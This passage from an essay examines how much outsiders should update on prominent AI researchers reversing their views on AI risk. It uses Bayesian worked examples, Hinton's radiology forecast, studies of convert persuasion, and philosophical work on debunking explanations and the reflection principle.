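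The large surveys make it unlikely that a third of all AI researchers went from hardly any concern to serious alarm between 2022 and 2023, with few moving the other way. Such a shift would almost certainly have raised the median conditional risk, which did not rise. A shift by one researcher in fifty would have been too small to notice, and larger shifts in both directions could have cancelled out.

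The evidence doesn't show what percentage of experienced researchers reverse, or whether builders do so more often than alignment researchers. A better estimate would require asking a large group, chosen in advance, the same precise questions over many years and publishing how far each person moved. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of more than 300 experts about AI. The panel could provide such an estimate if the institute keeps asking the same people about catastrophe and reports individual changes as well as medians.

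## How much a reversal should move an outsider

Someone who cannot judge the technical arguments about AI risk can still reason from the fact that Hinton changed his mind. Spelled out, the argument from reversal runs as follows:

1. Hinton knows the subject.
2. His change of mind went against his interests.
3. Evidence therefore explains the change better than bias does.
4. Other people who know the subject changed in the same direction, independently of him.

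People can cite Hinton's reversal to argue that outsiders should become more worried about AI risk, or Turner's to argue that they should become less worried, so this kind of argument needs some checking before anyone uses it.

Nearly all the evidence an outsider gets from a reversal is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's thinking is rather than about the subject itself, but it can still matter a lot. Clara, a hypothetical outsider, starts with a 10% probability that the risk from AI is serious. She guesses that a pioneer like Hinton would become publicly worried with probability 0.3 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it isn't. Such worry is therefore three times as probable if the risk is serious as if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

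Out of 100,000 imagined worlds, the risk is serious in 10,000, and the pioneer becomes worried in 3,000 of those. He also becomes worried in 9,000 of the 90,000 worlds where the risk isn't serious. When Clara hears that he is worried, she knows she is in one of these 12,000 worlds. The risk is serious in 3,000 of them, so her probability that it is serious should rise from 10% to 25%.

Her answer depends on the two guesses. If the pioneer would have become worried with probability 0.25 even in a safe world, her estimate should rise only from 10% to about 12%. The claims about Hinton's knowledge, interests and independence matter because they are reasons to think the two probabilities are far apart.

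### A forecast about radiologists

Hinton knows how neural networks learn, but forecasting their effects on the world also takes knowledge of companies, laws, customers and jobs. One of his best-known predictions partly tested his knowledge of those things.

At a Creative Destruction Lab conference on machine learning in Toronto on 27 October 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists now. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be 10 years". He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

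The narrow technical part of this prediction held up fairly well. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. But radiologists are still in demand. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience in 2016, cites Mousa's figures for 2025, when American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. According to Fortune (2026), about 4,333 radiologist jobs were open in March 2026, and employers took an average of 130 days to fill one. Hinton's more cautious ten-year timeline ended in October 2026, and a student who took his advice would have passed up one of the best-paid specialties in medicine.

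The forecast went wrong mostly for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Most models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them and have to know which to use. Reading images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. A company that retrains an approved model needs a new approval, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients.

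Hinton gave his own explanation to the podcast Big Technology in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He says that when AI makes scans cheaper to read, doctors order more of them. For example, if AI cut the time per scan by 30% and the lower price led to 50% more scans, radiologists would have 5% more reading to do (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). He also admits that he knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and did nothing but interpret scans.

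Hinton still thinks AI will end up reading nearly all scans. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his defence that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of the technical prediction, but not of the advice to stop training doctors. Gans likewise thinks that what AI can do with an image was within Hinton's expertise, but that the training decision depended on many things outside it.

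The case for AI risk includes both technical claims and claims about how institutions will act. Hinton is as good a judge as anyone of whether digital copies can pool what they learn, but he has no special knowledge of how quickly companies will hand decisions to machines or whether governments will step in. If he is again overestimating how quickly institutions will adopt AI, as he did with radiology, AI will gain power over people more slowly than he fears. However, running a software agent doesn't require a medical licence, so the barriers that protected radiologists may not exist in other fields.

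Hinton's radiology forecast is also only one forecast, and people remember it because it failed. A fair record would include his decades of confidence in neural networks, when most of his field thought he was wrong, and his 2015 remark that AI would arrive no sooner than 2070, which now looks far too slow. He has erred in both directions, so it would be hard to correct his present estimate by simply shifting it up or down. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), an interviewer suggested that he saw a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years. Hinton agreed, "more or less", and added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

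Bengio's expertise also counts in favour of his earlier view. He was already one of the most accomplished people in the field in 2019, when he read Russell's argument and carried on as before. An outsider who defers to him now needs a reason not to defer to his 2019 view instead. A good reason is that he has seen more since then, but much of what he saw was the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which outsiders could see too.

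Builders' opinions still have some value. No one has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, including the alignment researchers who have thought about them longest. Someone who understands how the systems learn can judge part of the question, and Clara's 0.3 and 0.1 might be reasonable for that part. Those numbers would be too far apart for a pioneer's views on what politicians will do.

### What a change of mind costs

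A scientist who calls his life's work dangerous seems to deserve trust similar to what many courts give to statements that damage the speaker. Courts are usually wary of second-hand reports of what somebody said, but many will accept a report that someone admitted owing money, because he would hardly have said something so damaging unless he believed it.

The exception helps to rule out lying, but a person can be sincere and wrong. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment conducted with Eagly and Chaiken that separates the two problems. Participants read about a small town whose main company threatened the local river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment.

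Some participants learned the lawyer's affiliations. If he had worked with environmental groups, they thought he was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. Others learned who his audience was. If he was speaking to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism, they suspected him of telling people what they wanted to hear, which is a reporting bias. In both cases, participants found him less persuasive than a lawyer whose identical message was unexpected because he came from industry or was addressing the company's workers.

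The experiment measured whom people believed without testing whether those speakers were right, and Wood notes that other studies did not always find the predicted effects. In a 1968 study, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker the audience knew nothing about. The distinction between reporting bias and knowledge bias is still useful. A change of mind that requires personal sacrifice is good evidence against a reporting bias but much weaker evidence against a knowledge bias, because people can also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

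The change was hard on Hinton and Bengio, who have both described regret or distress. Bengio told the BBC in 2023 that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their identity around doing good. The BBC's headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never told anyone that. Hinton also lost some standing, since The New Republic describes him as having gained a reputation as an alarmist.

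On the other side, Hinton was ready to retire, and he and Bengio now have the attention of senators and television audiences. Bengio also has a new, well-funded institute. But the money arrived in 2025 and 2026, and he could hardly have counted on it in spring 2023, so it can't explain why he became worried, though it could make it harder for him to stop worrying.

The same test applies to the optimists. If Hinton's departure from Google is evidence that he meant what he said, then Garriga-Alonso's departure from safety research is evidence that he did too. Turner publicly called some of his best-known work irrelevant, which must have been unpleasant. His job at Google DeepMind, like Bengio's institute, came too late to have caused his change of mind, but it may have made his new belief more comfortable to keep.

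All of these people were probably sincere. That removes the same objection to trusting each side, so it doesn't help an outsider choose between them.

### Grief, age and guilt

A sincere person may still have changed their mind for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Grief is one possible reason in Hinton's case, but his losses seem to have made him want more AI, and his warnings came years later. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports that he lost his first wife to ovarian cancer and that his second wife later developed another form of cancer. It also reports that he urged doctors to adopt AI. He had seen the shortcomings of existing medical technology first-hand and was particularly passionate about deep learning as a remedy.

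Age doesn't explain the reversals any better. It might explain Hinton's, but Bengio was not yet sixty when he became alarmed. LeCun is older than Bengio, and Sutton has been in the field longer, but neither is worried.

Guilt is harder to dismiss as a motive, but it can't easily explain the original change of mind, because a researcher has to believe his work is dangerous before he can feel guilty about it. Guilt might keep him campaigning after the evidence has changed, since warning the public may feel like making amends. Hinton also says he would make the same decisions again, which suggests he isn't looking for forgiveness.

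Relief from dread fits the optimists better as a motive, because they were afraid before they changed their minds. An alignment researcher who expects a catastrophe is frightened for years, then finds an argument that lets him stop. This would be motivated reasoning, which Bengio blames for his own delay. He wrote in 2023 that on some days he wished he could brush his fears away, and that people tend to look for comfort in reassuring arguments. The alarmed builders are slightly more credible on this point, since they moved towards the more unpleasant conclusion. But the optimists also felt pressure to stay pessimistic. Turner had avoided thinking that alignment was solvable because that seemed insufficiently sceptical.

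People can easily find a motive for any change of mind after it has happened, so an outsider who finds one should still count the reversal as evidence, but give it less weight. She can do this by bringing closer together her probabilities of a reversal if the risk is serious and if it isn't. Suppose Clara thinks there is an extra 10% chance that a pioneer who would otherwise have stayed calm will become worried for personal reasons, whether or not the risk is serious. The probability that he becomes worried rises from 0.3 to 0.37 if the risk is serious and from 0.1 to 0.19 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to just under 2, so his reversal raises her probability that the risk is serious from 10% to about 18%, instead of to 25%.

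### Whether Hinton and Bengio count as two

If another pioneer becomes worried independently, his reversal is evidence as strong as Hinton's. He becomes worried in 900 of the 3,000 dangerous worlds Clara had left and in 900 of the 9,000 safe ones, so her probability of danger is now 50%.

But if he simply copies Hinton, he becomes worried in all 12,000 of those worlds, and Clara should stay at 25%, even if he is a brilliant scientist. She should also stay there if he copies Hinton only 80% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether Hinton is right or wrong, because that leaves 2,400 dangerous worlds and 7,200 safe ones, which is still 25% dangerous. He adds evidence only if he is more likely to join Hinton when Hinton is right. If he would join him with probability 0.6 in a dangerous world and 0.4 in a safe one, she should move from 25% to 33%.

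The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued along these lines that a novice should not simply "go by the numbers" when experts disagree. *When experts disagree* (2006) agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but objects that the principle behind his argument is not true in general. It could fail if a follower chooses his leader with care. If Bengio had studied Hinton's and LeCun's reasoning and decided to follow Hinton, his choice would be evidence about which of them reasons better, even if he added no argument of his own. In the calculation, he would then be less likely to follow Hinton if Hinton is wrong than if Hinton is right.

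Bengio's concern grew during the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed the open letter calling for a pause before Hinton left Google, so he did not copy Hinton's conclusion. But in his August 2023 essay, he credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May for the argument that human-level AI would automatically become superhuman because computers share knowledge so much faster than people do. An outsider who already counted that argument when Hinton made it shouldn't count it again when Bengio repeats it.

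The bigger problem is that Hinton and Bengio were reacting to the same events. ChatGPT helped alarm Bengio and, according to the University of Toronto, Hinton too. If fluent language turns out to be a poor guide to how close AI is to general intelligence, it will have misled them both. But they drew on different knowledge to interpret these events, since Hinton had been working on analogue hardware and Bengio on deliberate reasoning. Their reversals together are therefore stronger evidence than one alone, but weaker than two independent ones.

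Experts who know each other can share a blind spot. Gans recalls that neither Bengio nor Sutton challenged Hinton's advice about radiologists in 2016, and The Decoder reports that the video shows Sutton nodding. Panelists often don't challenge each other, so this isn't firm evidence that they agreed. But an audience member who thought three leading scientists agreed would have been more confident in a mistaken forecast, even though none of the three was an expert on hospitals.

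Reversals towards optimism also count for less when they rest on the same evidence. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple were both encouraged by how recent language models behave, so a flaw in that evidence would affect them both. One person's reversal can also influence others. A sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study raised an estimate partly because of how much risk Hinton and other developers saw, so treating that change as independent evidence would count Hinton's view twice.

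### People who stay put, and people who go the other way

Clara also has to count pioneers who haven't become worried, like LeCun. If a pioneer becomes worried with probability 0.3 when the risk is serious and 0.1 when it isn't, he stays put with probability 0.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. His staying put is therefore evidence against a serious risk, but weak evidence, because most pioneers would stay put in either case. A reversal towards optimism is much stronger evidence. Suppose an alignment researcher becomes reassured with probability 0.1 if the risk is serious and 0.3 if it isn't. The table shows what happens as Clara hears about four people in turn, assuming they are independent.

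| What Clara hears | Dangerous worlds left | Safe worlds left | Her probability of serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| A pioneer becomes worried | 3,000 | 9,000 | 25% |
| Another pioneer becomes worried | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| A third pioneer stays put | 630 | 810 | 44% |
| An alignment researcher becomes optimistic | 63 | 243 | 21% |

If she then heard that another independent alignment researcher had become optimistic, her estimate would drop to about 8%, slightly below where it began. The order of the news doesn't affect the result, though in practice people tend to remember whatever they heard first.

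Researchers who don't change their minds matter more than they appear to in the table. If an outsider had heard about the two worried pioneers and then learned that ten others had independently kept their views, her probability would fall from 50% to between 7% and 8%. Since people who keep their views seldom make the news, an outsider who updates on every story she reads will drift towards the views of whichever converts reporters prefer to cover.

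The calculation treats "the risk is serious" as a single claim, but the researchers didn't all change their minds about the same thing. Clara's 10% might be the product of a 50% chance that AI surpasses humans in the period she cares about and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Hinton's reversal was mostly about when such AI would arrive, so she might raise the first figure to 80%, which makes her total 16%. Garriga-Alonso's optimism is about how the systems behave, so she might also cut the second figure to 10%, which brings her total to 8%. She can learn from both reversals because they don't conflict. If she already expected such AI soon, Hinton's change of mind should hardly have changed her estimate.

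### How audiences respond to converts

People don't calculate as Clara does when they hear a convert speak. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested how people do respond. They used a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who helped lead the campaign against genetically modified crops and later came to support the crops. They divided 727 American adults into three groups and showed each group a different cut of the talk.

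In the plainest version, which lasted 90 seconds, Lynas said that the crops need less insecticide, that they bring large benefits to farmers in developing countries, that farmers want them enough to pirate them, and that the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In a version of similar length, he also described his earlier beliefs on these points and called them myths. In a version of over three minutes, he added that he had changed his mind after he realised that his opposition to the crops clashed with his respect for climate science, and started to read the research.

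The researchers had two main explanations for why converts might be persuasive: audiences might trust a speaker who admits a mistake, or they might find his arguments stronger. They found support only for the second. Participants who heard about the conversion did not rate Lynas as significantly more credible, but they rated his arguments about 0.28 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people who rated the arguments higher were more favourable to the crops. The longer account of how he changed his mind worked no better than the short one.

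Some details weaken this result. Over half of those who watched the plain version also thought that Lynas had changed his mind, so the groups differed less than the researchers intended. Participants reported their attitudes before they rated the arguments, and some may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked the conclusion. Lyons and colleagues point out that they tested only one speaker on one subject, which few participants knew much about. They also cite a 1975 experiment in which people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drinking, so personal history seems to help in some settings.

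In a later experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues found that messages from converts improved unvaccinated Americans' attitudes to vaccination but did not directly reduce their resistance to it. This suggests that a convert can change what people think more easily than what they are willing to do.

In the Lynas experiment, the four claims were the same in every version, yet they seemed stronger when people knew that the speaker had once rejected them. Part of this may be reasonable, because a convert who rebuts his old beliefs gives his audience more information than an advocate who ignores them. But an outsider to the AI debate who thinks she is judging Hinton's argument on its merits may already have given it extra credit because he changed his mind. If she then treats his reversal as further evidence, she has counted it twice. She could guard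 against this by asking how convincing she would find the argument if an unknown graduate student had written it.

### Reasons before biography

An outsider who can assess a person's reasons should do so and mostly ignore the life story. Checking Hinton's claim that identical copies of a model can share what they learn takes only arithmetic and a rough idea of what a weight is. Turner's full theorem about power-seeking is difficult, but anyone can count the cases for a machine with two buttons and see that the answer depends on how many end states the modeller included. Once she has checked these points, it hardly matters that Hinton won a Nobel Prize or that Turner once believed the opposite.

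Suppose Clara reads Hinton's argument about digital copies, finds it sound, and moves from 10% to 25%. She then learns that this argument is what changed his mind. If she applies the likelihood ratio of 3 again, she will reach 50%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. His reversal should move her further only to the extent that he could judge something she could not, such as whether the argument fits the networks companies build. If she gives his judgment a ratio of 1.2, she should go from 25% to about 29%.

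An outsider can split a person's case into steps and judge each one separately. She can check for herself Hinton's claim that digital models can be copied. She may want to rely on his experience for how fast the systems are improving, with some allowance for his record of predicting dates. Whether a system would try to take control is a question for argument and experiment, and he is no more qualified to judge it than the alignment researchers who disagree with him. She may know as much as he does about what governments will do.

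The weakness of this approach is that outsiders often think they have understood a technical argument when they haven't, because it takes some expertise to tell. If Clara spends an afternoon on an argument and decides that a Turing Award winner has made an elementary mistake, she has most likely misread him. His biography is useful here as a check on her own reliability, and as a reason to go back to the argument, or to other experts who have criticised it, before she trusts her refutation.

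Outsiders cannot examine some reasons, such as Dalrymple's impressions from talking to language models, or Bengio's proof while it is unpublished. They then have to rely almost entirely on the person's record and motives, which justify only a small change of mind.

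## Whether long immersion locks views in

An outsider who trusts an expert's record is assuming that decades in a subject improve a person's judgment of it, but they could also make it worse. Long immersion might change how people respond to new evidence in any of these ways:

- It might entrench them. Entrenched veterans move less than newcomers who see the same evidence, and they keep finding reasons to discount it.
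- It might give them insight. Insightful veterans move sooner than newcomers when the evidence is good, ignore false alarms, and tend to end up agreeing with each other.
- It might delay them. Delayed veterans explain contrary evidence away until there is too much of it, then change abruptly. Afterwards they can list things they should have taken seriously years before.

Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 3% chance that AI risk is serious, and five pieces of evidence arrive over several years, each of which should double the odds. The entrenched veteran raises the odds by only a fifth each time. The insightful one anticipates the last three pieces after seeing the first two. The delayed one finds an excuse to dismiss each of the first four, then accepts all five at once.

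| Pieces of evidence so far | Fair-minded newcomer | Entrenched veteran | Insightful veteran | Delayed veteran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 11% | 4% | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 50% | 3% |
| 4 | 33% | 6% | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 50% | 50% |

We can't tell the delayed veteran from the insightful one by their final opinions alone, even though the insightful one reached hers three steps earlier. We also need to know what each believed along the way, which newspapers rarely report.

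### What a reversal refutes

Hinton's and Bengio's reversals show that long immersion in a subject doesn't fix everyone's views for life, though hardly anybody believes it does. Some people conclude from them that immersion doesn't lock views in at all, but it could still make people less likely to change their minds. Suppose evidence arrives that ought to change anyone's mind, and 60 out of 100 newcomers change theirs but only 15 out of 100 veterans do. Immersion would then have cut the rate of change to a quarter, and there would still be 15 veterans whose reversals could be reported.

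The argument also leaves out how late a reversal came. A builder who had good reason to worry in 2015 but didn't start worrying until 2023 counts the same as one who changed his mind within a week of seeing the evidence.

Bengio read Stuart Russell's argument in 2019 and acted on it in the spring of 2023, which gives a rough measure of how long he took to change his views. Some of those four years may not have been delay. He had set the argument aside mainly because human-level AI seemed so distant, and the evidence that it was closer came largely with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Other researchers' views shifted at about the same time. In the large surveys, their median forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in 2023. Bengio therefore doesn't seem to have been slower than his colleagues, though the whole field may have been slow.

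It seems Bengio could have changed his mind earlier. When ChatGPT came out, he was already working on his own method for deliberate reasoning, which was a reason to doubt that human-level AI was a century away. But he drew that conclusion only after he saw what OpenAI had done without his method. Perhaps he needed both his own work and OpenAI's result to be convinced, since researchers pursue many ideas that they don't expect to work.

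The other detail is harder to excuse. In his 2026 letter, Bengio says he used to tell himself that other people would find fixes for any catastrophic risk before it was too late. That belief had nothing to do with ChatGPT, so he could have tested it in 2019 by asking safety researchers whether they had a fix. When he finally read their work in 2023, he concluded that nobody had one. If immersion delayed him, it was probably in testing this belief.

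His change was also fairly abrupt, as the delay claim predicts. Even by the slower account in his essay, it took several months, after four years in which his view hadn't changed. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared less than four months apart, so someone who weighed the evidence without bias would also have changed their mind quickly.

Decades of scientific training might also delay a researcher's precautions without distorting his estimate of the risk. Bengio recounts a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. They could have agreed on the 10% and still acted very differently. Scientific training rewards Fermi's kind of caution, because scientists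 who announce unlikely results are usually wrong.

### Veterans who moved in opposite directions

The reversals do not establish that immersion gives insight into how dangerous AI is. Citing only the immersed researchers who changed their minds is selective, since LeCun and Sutton are as immersed as anyone and did not change theirs. Among those who did, Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, while Turner and Garriga-Alonso became more hopeful. If immersion had given all of them insight into the danger, they should have been moving toward the same answer.

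Bengio has an analogy from machine learning that helps explain the disagreement. Several models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different answers for cases unlike anything in the data. For example, two networks trained to sort photographs of cats and dogs might label every cat and dog the same way but give opposite answers for a fox. Experienced researchers have all had to understand existing AI systems, but no one has data on systems much smarter than people. They could therefore be excellent judges of present systems and still contradict each other about future ones. This explains the disagreement without accusing anyone of bias, but it also means that their insight mostly doesn't extend to the future systems that people worry about.

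The insight claim is more plausible if the two groups were immersed in different things. For example, a builder and a risk theorist might both start by putting the risk at 50%. The builder's experience gives him good reason to divide his odds by four, which lowers his estimate to 20%. The theorist learns arguments that give her good reason to multiply her odds by four, which raises her estimate to 80%. Each then learns what the other knows, so he multiplies his odds by four, she divides hers by four, and both return to 50%. They have moved 30 points in opposite directions, and both are better informed than before.

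Opposite reversals can therefore both reflect insight if the converts end up with similar views. There is some sign of this. Hinton usually puts the risk at 10 to 20%, and Turner's gut feeling in 2025 was at least 10%, although they started from opposite sides. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, because they were estimating different outcomes and neither set a deadline. They may also have ended up close together simply because anyone who gives up an extreme view has to move towards the middle.

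The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment is evidence that views on AI risk don't converge easily. Sceptical and concerned participants spent eight weeks learning each other's arguments and still finished with risk estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Eight weeks of argument may not replace years of experience, but if so, it is hard to see how either side could pass on what it knows.

### Whether people move when they meet what they had missed

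If differences in immersion explain the opposite reversals, people should change their minds when they encounter what their own immersion left out, which is the risk arguments for builders and working systems for risk theorists. Immersion would then be fairly harmless, and wider experience would correct its effects.

Garriga-Alonso's case does not fit well with the hypothesis that a person's career can keep existing evidence out of view. He had studied the alignment problem for years and became hopeful when he saw how well language models behaved, but he was mostly responding to new evidence, since the models that reassured him were new to everybody. He had also worked at FAR.AI, which runs experiments on such models, so his career had hardly kept him away from them.

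Dalrymple fits the hypothesis less well. He already had experience with working systems, because he had put questions to every new model since GPT-2. According to the hypothesis, working systems should reassure people like him, but the system that first alarmed him was a working Go program.

Bengio did almost the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for a builder. Russell's argument did not change his mind, but a working system of the kind he knew best later did. His wider reading about safety also influenced him, after he had reason to think the subject was urgent.

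Hinton already had doubts about controlling AI in 2015, but his shift in 2023 came from his own research. Working on analogue hardware made him see how valuable it is that digital networks can be copied. Someone who had never tried to build such hardware would have had less reason to notice this. His case therefore supports the claim that immersion brings insight. It also supports, a little, the claim that immersion delays changes of mind, since he had known the relevant facts about digital computers for decades.

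Turner is a partial fit. He changed his mind in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before he moved from theory to experiments, so working systems can't have been the main cause. He was re-examining theory with Quintin Pope, and came away with an account of how rewards change a network's weights. His earlier theorems about optimal policies had entirely left out training, which people who build these systems deal with every day.

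The hypothesis that long immersion locks views in therefore explains little on its own. More of the cases fit a different pattern, in which a researcher's view rested on an assumption and changed when that assumption failed. Bengio had assumed that human-level AI was far off, Hinton that the brain had the better method, and Turner that a trained system would tend to pursue its reward. Arguments about the conclusion had little effect while the researcher still held the assumption, which would explain why a chatbot alarmed Bengio when Russell's book hadn't. When the assumption failed, much else in his thinking had to change quickly. This would account for the late, abrupt reversals without implying that anyone had been dishonest.

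This pattern is easy to find in hindsight, because people who describe a change of mind look for a turning point. A better approach is to ask people who haven't changed their minds which assumption their view depends on, then see whether they do if it proves false. LeCun has clearly stated his, that language models can't plan or understand the physical world. If language models come to do both, his response will be a fairer test than any of the past reversals.

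### Disagreeing with one's past self

A person who reverses their view disagrees with their earlier self, who was equally intelligent and had the same education and much of the same evidence. Disagreement with someone like that would normally be a reason for doubt. Should Bengio have been worried in 2023 that his new view contradicted the one he held in 2019?

On the arrival date, he had an easy answer, because he had seen ChatGPT and his earlier self hadn't. The answer is harder when the evidence has stayed the same. David Christensen, a philosopher who works on disagreement, gives an example from his own work in an interview with 3:16. He used to see a close relation between the principle that people should move their views towards those of equally qualified people who disagree with them and the principle that any body of evidence supports only one fully rational opinion. He has since "completely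 changed" his mind and thinks the principles are largely separate. He and his "former self" reasoned differently about the same subject, with no experiment to settle the question.

A person's later view deserves more trust than their earlier one only if they can point to new evidence or to a mistake. Dalrymple was an optimist as a child, a pessimist from 2016 and an optimist again from 2025, so always trusting the latest view would have meant endorsing each of his opinions in turn. Turner can point to a mistake. His theorem counts the goals a system could have, but training does not pick goals at random, and that was already true when he was proving the theorem.

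A standard argument that a rational person's opinions must fit together over time uses bets. Suppose one friend thinks an event is 20% likely and another thinks it is 60% likely. A bookmaker can pay the first friend $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, then sell the second friend an identical ticket for $60. The pair loses $40 whether or not the event happens. If the bookmaker can foresee that one person will change from the first opinion to the second, he can do the same to that person, which seems to show that the person is irrational.

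Christensen objects that the trick works just as well on the friends, yet nobody thinks each of them must therefore adopt the other's opinion. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree that there is no general rational pressure to keep one's opinions consistent over time, though they argue that particular cases are different. If they are right, Bengio had no obligation to keep his 2019 opinion and only needed to give it the attention he would give a well-informed colleague's.

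### Oxford, Harvard and twenty years in a laboratory

Most veterans have the opposite problem, because they still hold the views you would expect from their training. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen describes his own case in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture about beliefs people hold because of their upbringing. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work in philosophy, mainly because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts.

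At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask whether a statement was analytic, true just because of what its words mean, or synthetic. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic if anything is, while "All bachelors are tetchy" is synthetic, since its truth would depend on what bachelors are like. In his second year he read a famous attack on the distinction by W. V. Quine, who taught at Harvard. He worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. Later he noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction. He couldn't believe this was an accident, and it disturbed him that he would probably have agreed with them if he had chosen Harvard instead.

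Cohen turned the worry into an argument. It isn't rational to believe one thing over a rival when you know you lack good reason to. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival. Many people, on reflection, have to admit that they were given their beliefs without any better grounds than the other side had. So their beliefs are irrational. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he thought it was at least hard to say where it went wrong. Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, calls it fallacious.

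One reply is that immersion gives people a deeper understanding of their own side's case. An alignment researcher knows much better versions of the argument for catastrophe than the ones critics attack. Cohen answers that this helps only if you have reason to think the other side's case is shallower, and an experienced builder presumably has a deeper case for calm than any the researcher has heard. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post on Cohen's example, argues more bluntly that if each side's reasons are equally weighty and each is merely more familiar with its own, this should immediately undermine your belief.

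The argument is weaker where one side can show that it has better grounds. Cohen notes that someone who grew up believing the earth is round needn't be troubled that a different upbringing would have made him a flat-earther. In much of the disagreement about AI, neither side can yet show that it has better grounds.

It also applies less well to AI researchers than to Cohen, because few of them chose their careers as he chose Oxford. Someone who joins a risk institute is often worried already, so the institute may not have caused the worry. It applies slightly less still to converts. Hardly anybody could say that Bengio fears AI because he spent his career building it. But he now runs a safety organisation, and if he is still alarmed in ten years, people could reasonably ask how much of his alarm comes from his new surroundings.

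"You only believe that because you work in a laboratory" is a debunking explanation, which is supposed to discredit a belief by describing where it came from. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes the usual form, in which a person learns that some process would have produced his belief whether or not it was true, and so should abandon it. The paper's example is someone who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous and then discovers that he has a virus that makes its victims think so.

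Explaining a belief doesn't always discredit it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and is also a good reason for it. Twenty years in a laboratory could likewise give a researcher good reason to be calm about AI, if he is calm because he has watched hundreds of systems fail harmlessly. They could also explain his calm without justifying it, if colleagues and salary would have kept him calm however dangerous the technology was.

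The reversals help show whether working in a laboratory would make researchers calm about AI even if it were dangerous. Two of the most experienced builders became alarmed when the systems improved, so a career in building AI does not guarantee calm regardless of what the systems do. It could still have a milder influence that most builders never overcome.

### Two students and a coin

Researchers choose their own careers, but a thought experiment can remove that complication. Ruth and Samuel are equally able, have read the same things, and both put the conditional risk from advanced AI at 30%. A coin toss sends Ruth to an AI laboratory for twenty years and Samuel to an institute that studies catastrophic risk. Both know that people who spend twenty years at the laboratory reliably end up putting the risk at 10%, while those who spend twenty years at the institute end up at 50%. What should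 Ruth and Samuel believe after the toss, before either starts work?

Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle bears directly on this. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, puts it simply: people should treat their future selves as experts, so that their confidence in a claim now equals the confidence they expect to have later. In symbols,

P(A | p_t(A) = x) = x

Here p_t(A) is the probability you will give A at a later time t. If you suppose that you will then think A 10% likely, then on that supposition you should think it 10% likely now.

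Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a looser version for people whose opinions aren't precise numbers. It requires only that your present opinion lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to have. He gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although his own procedures guarantee that he will say less than 20% in the morning, whatever data arrives overnight. His procedures are clearly flawed, and viewers would do better to ignore the evening forecast.

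Before the toss, Ruth's and Samuel's 30% estimates fit the principle, because each has an even chance of ending at 10% or 50%, which averages to 30%. After it, the principle seems to require Ruth to drop to 10% at once and Samuel to rise to 50%. They would then disagree by 40 points despite having the same information, since they have learned only how the coin landed, which is no evidence about AI.

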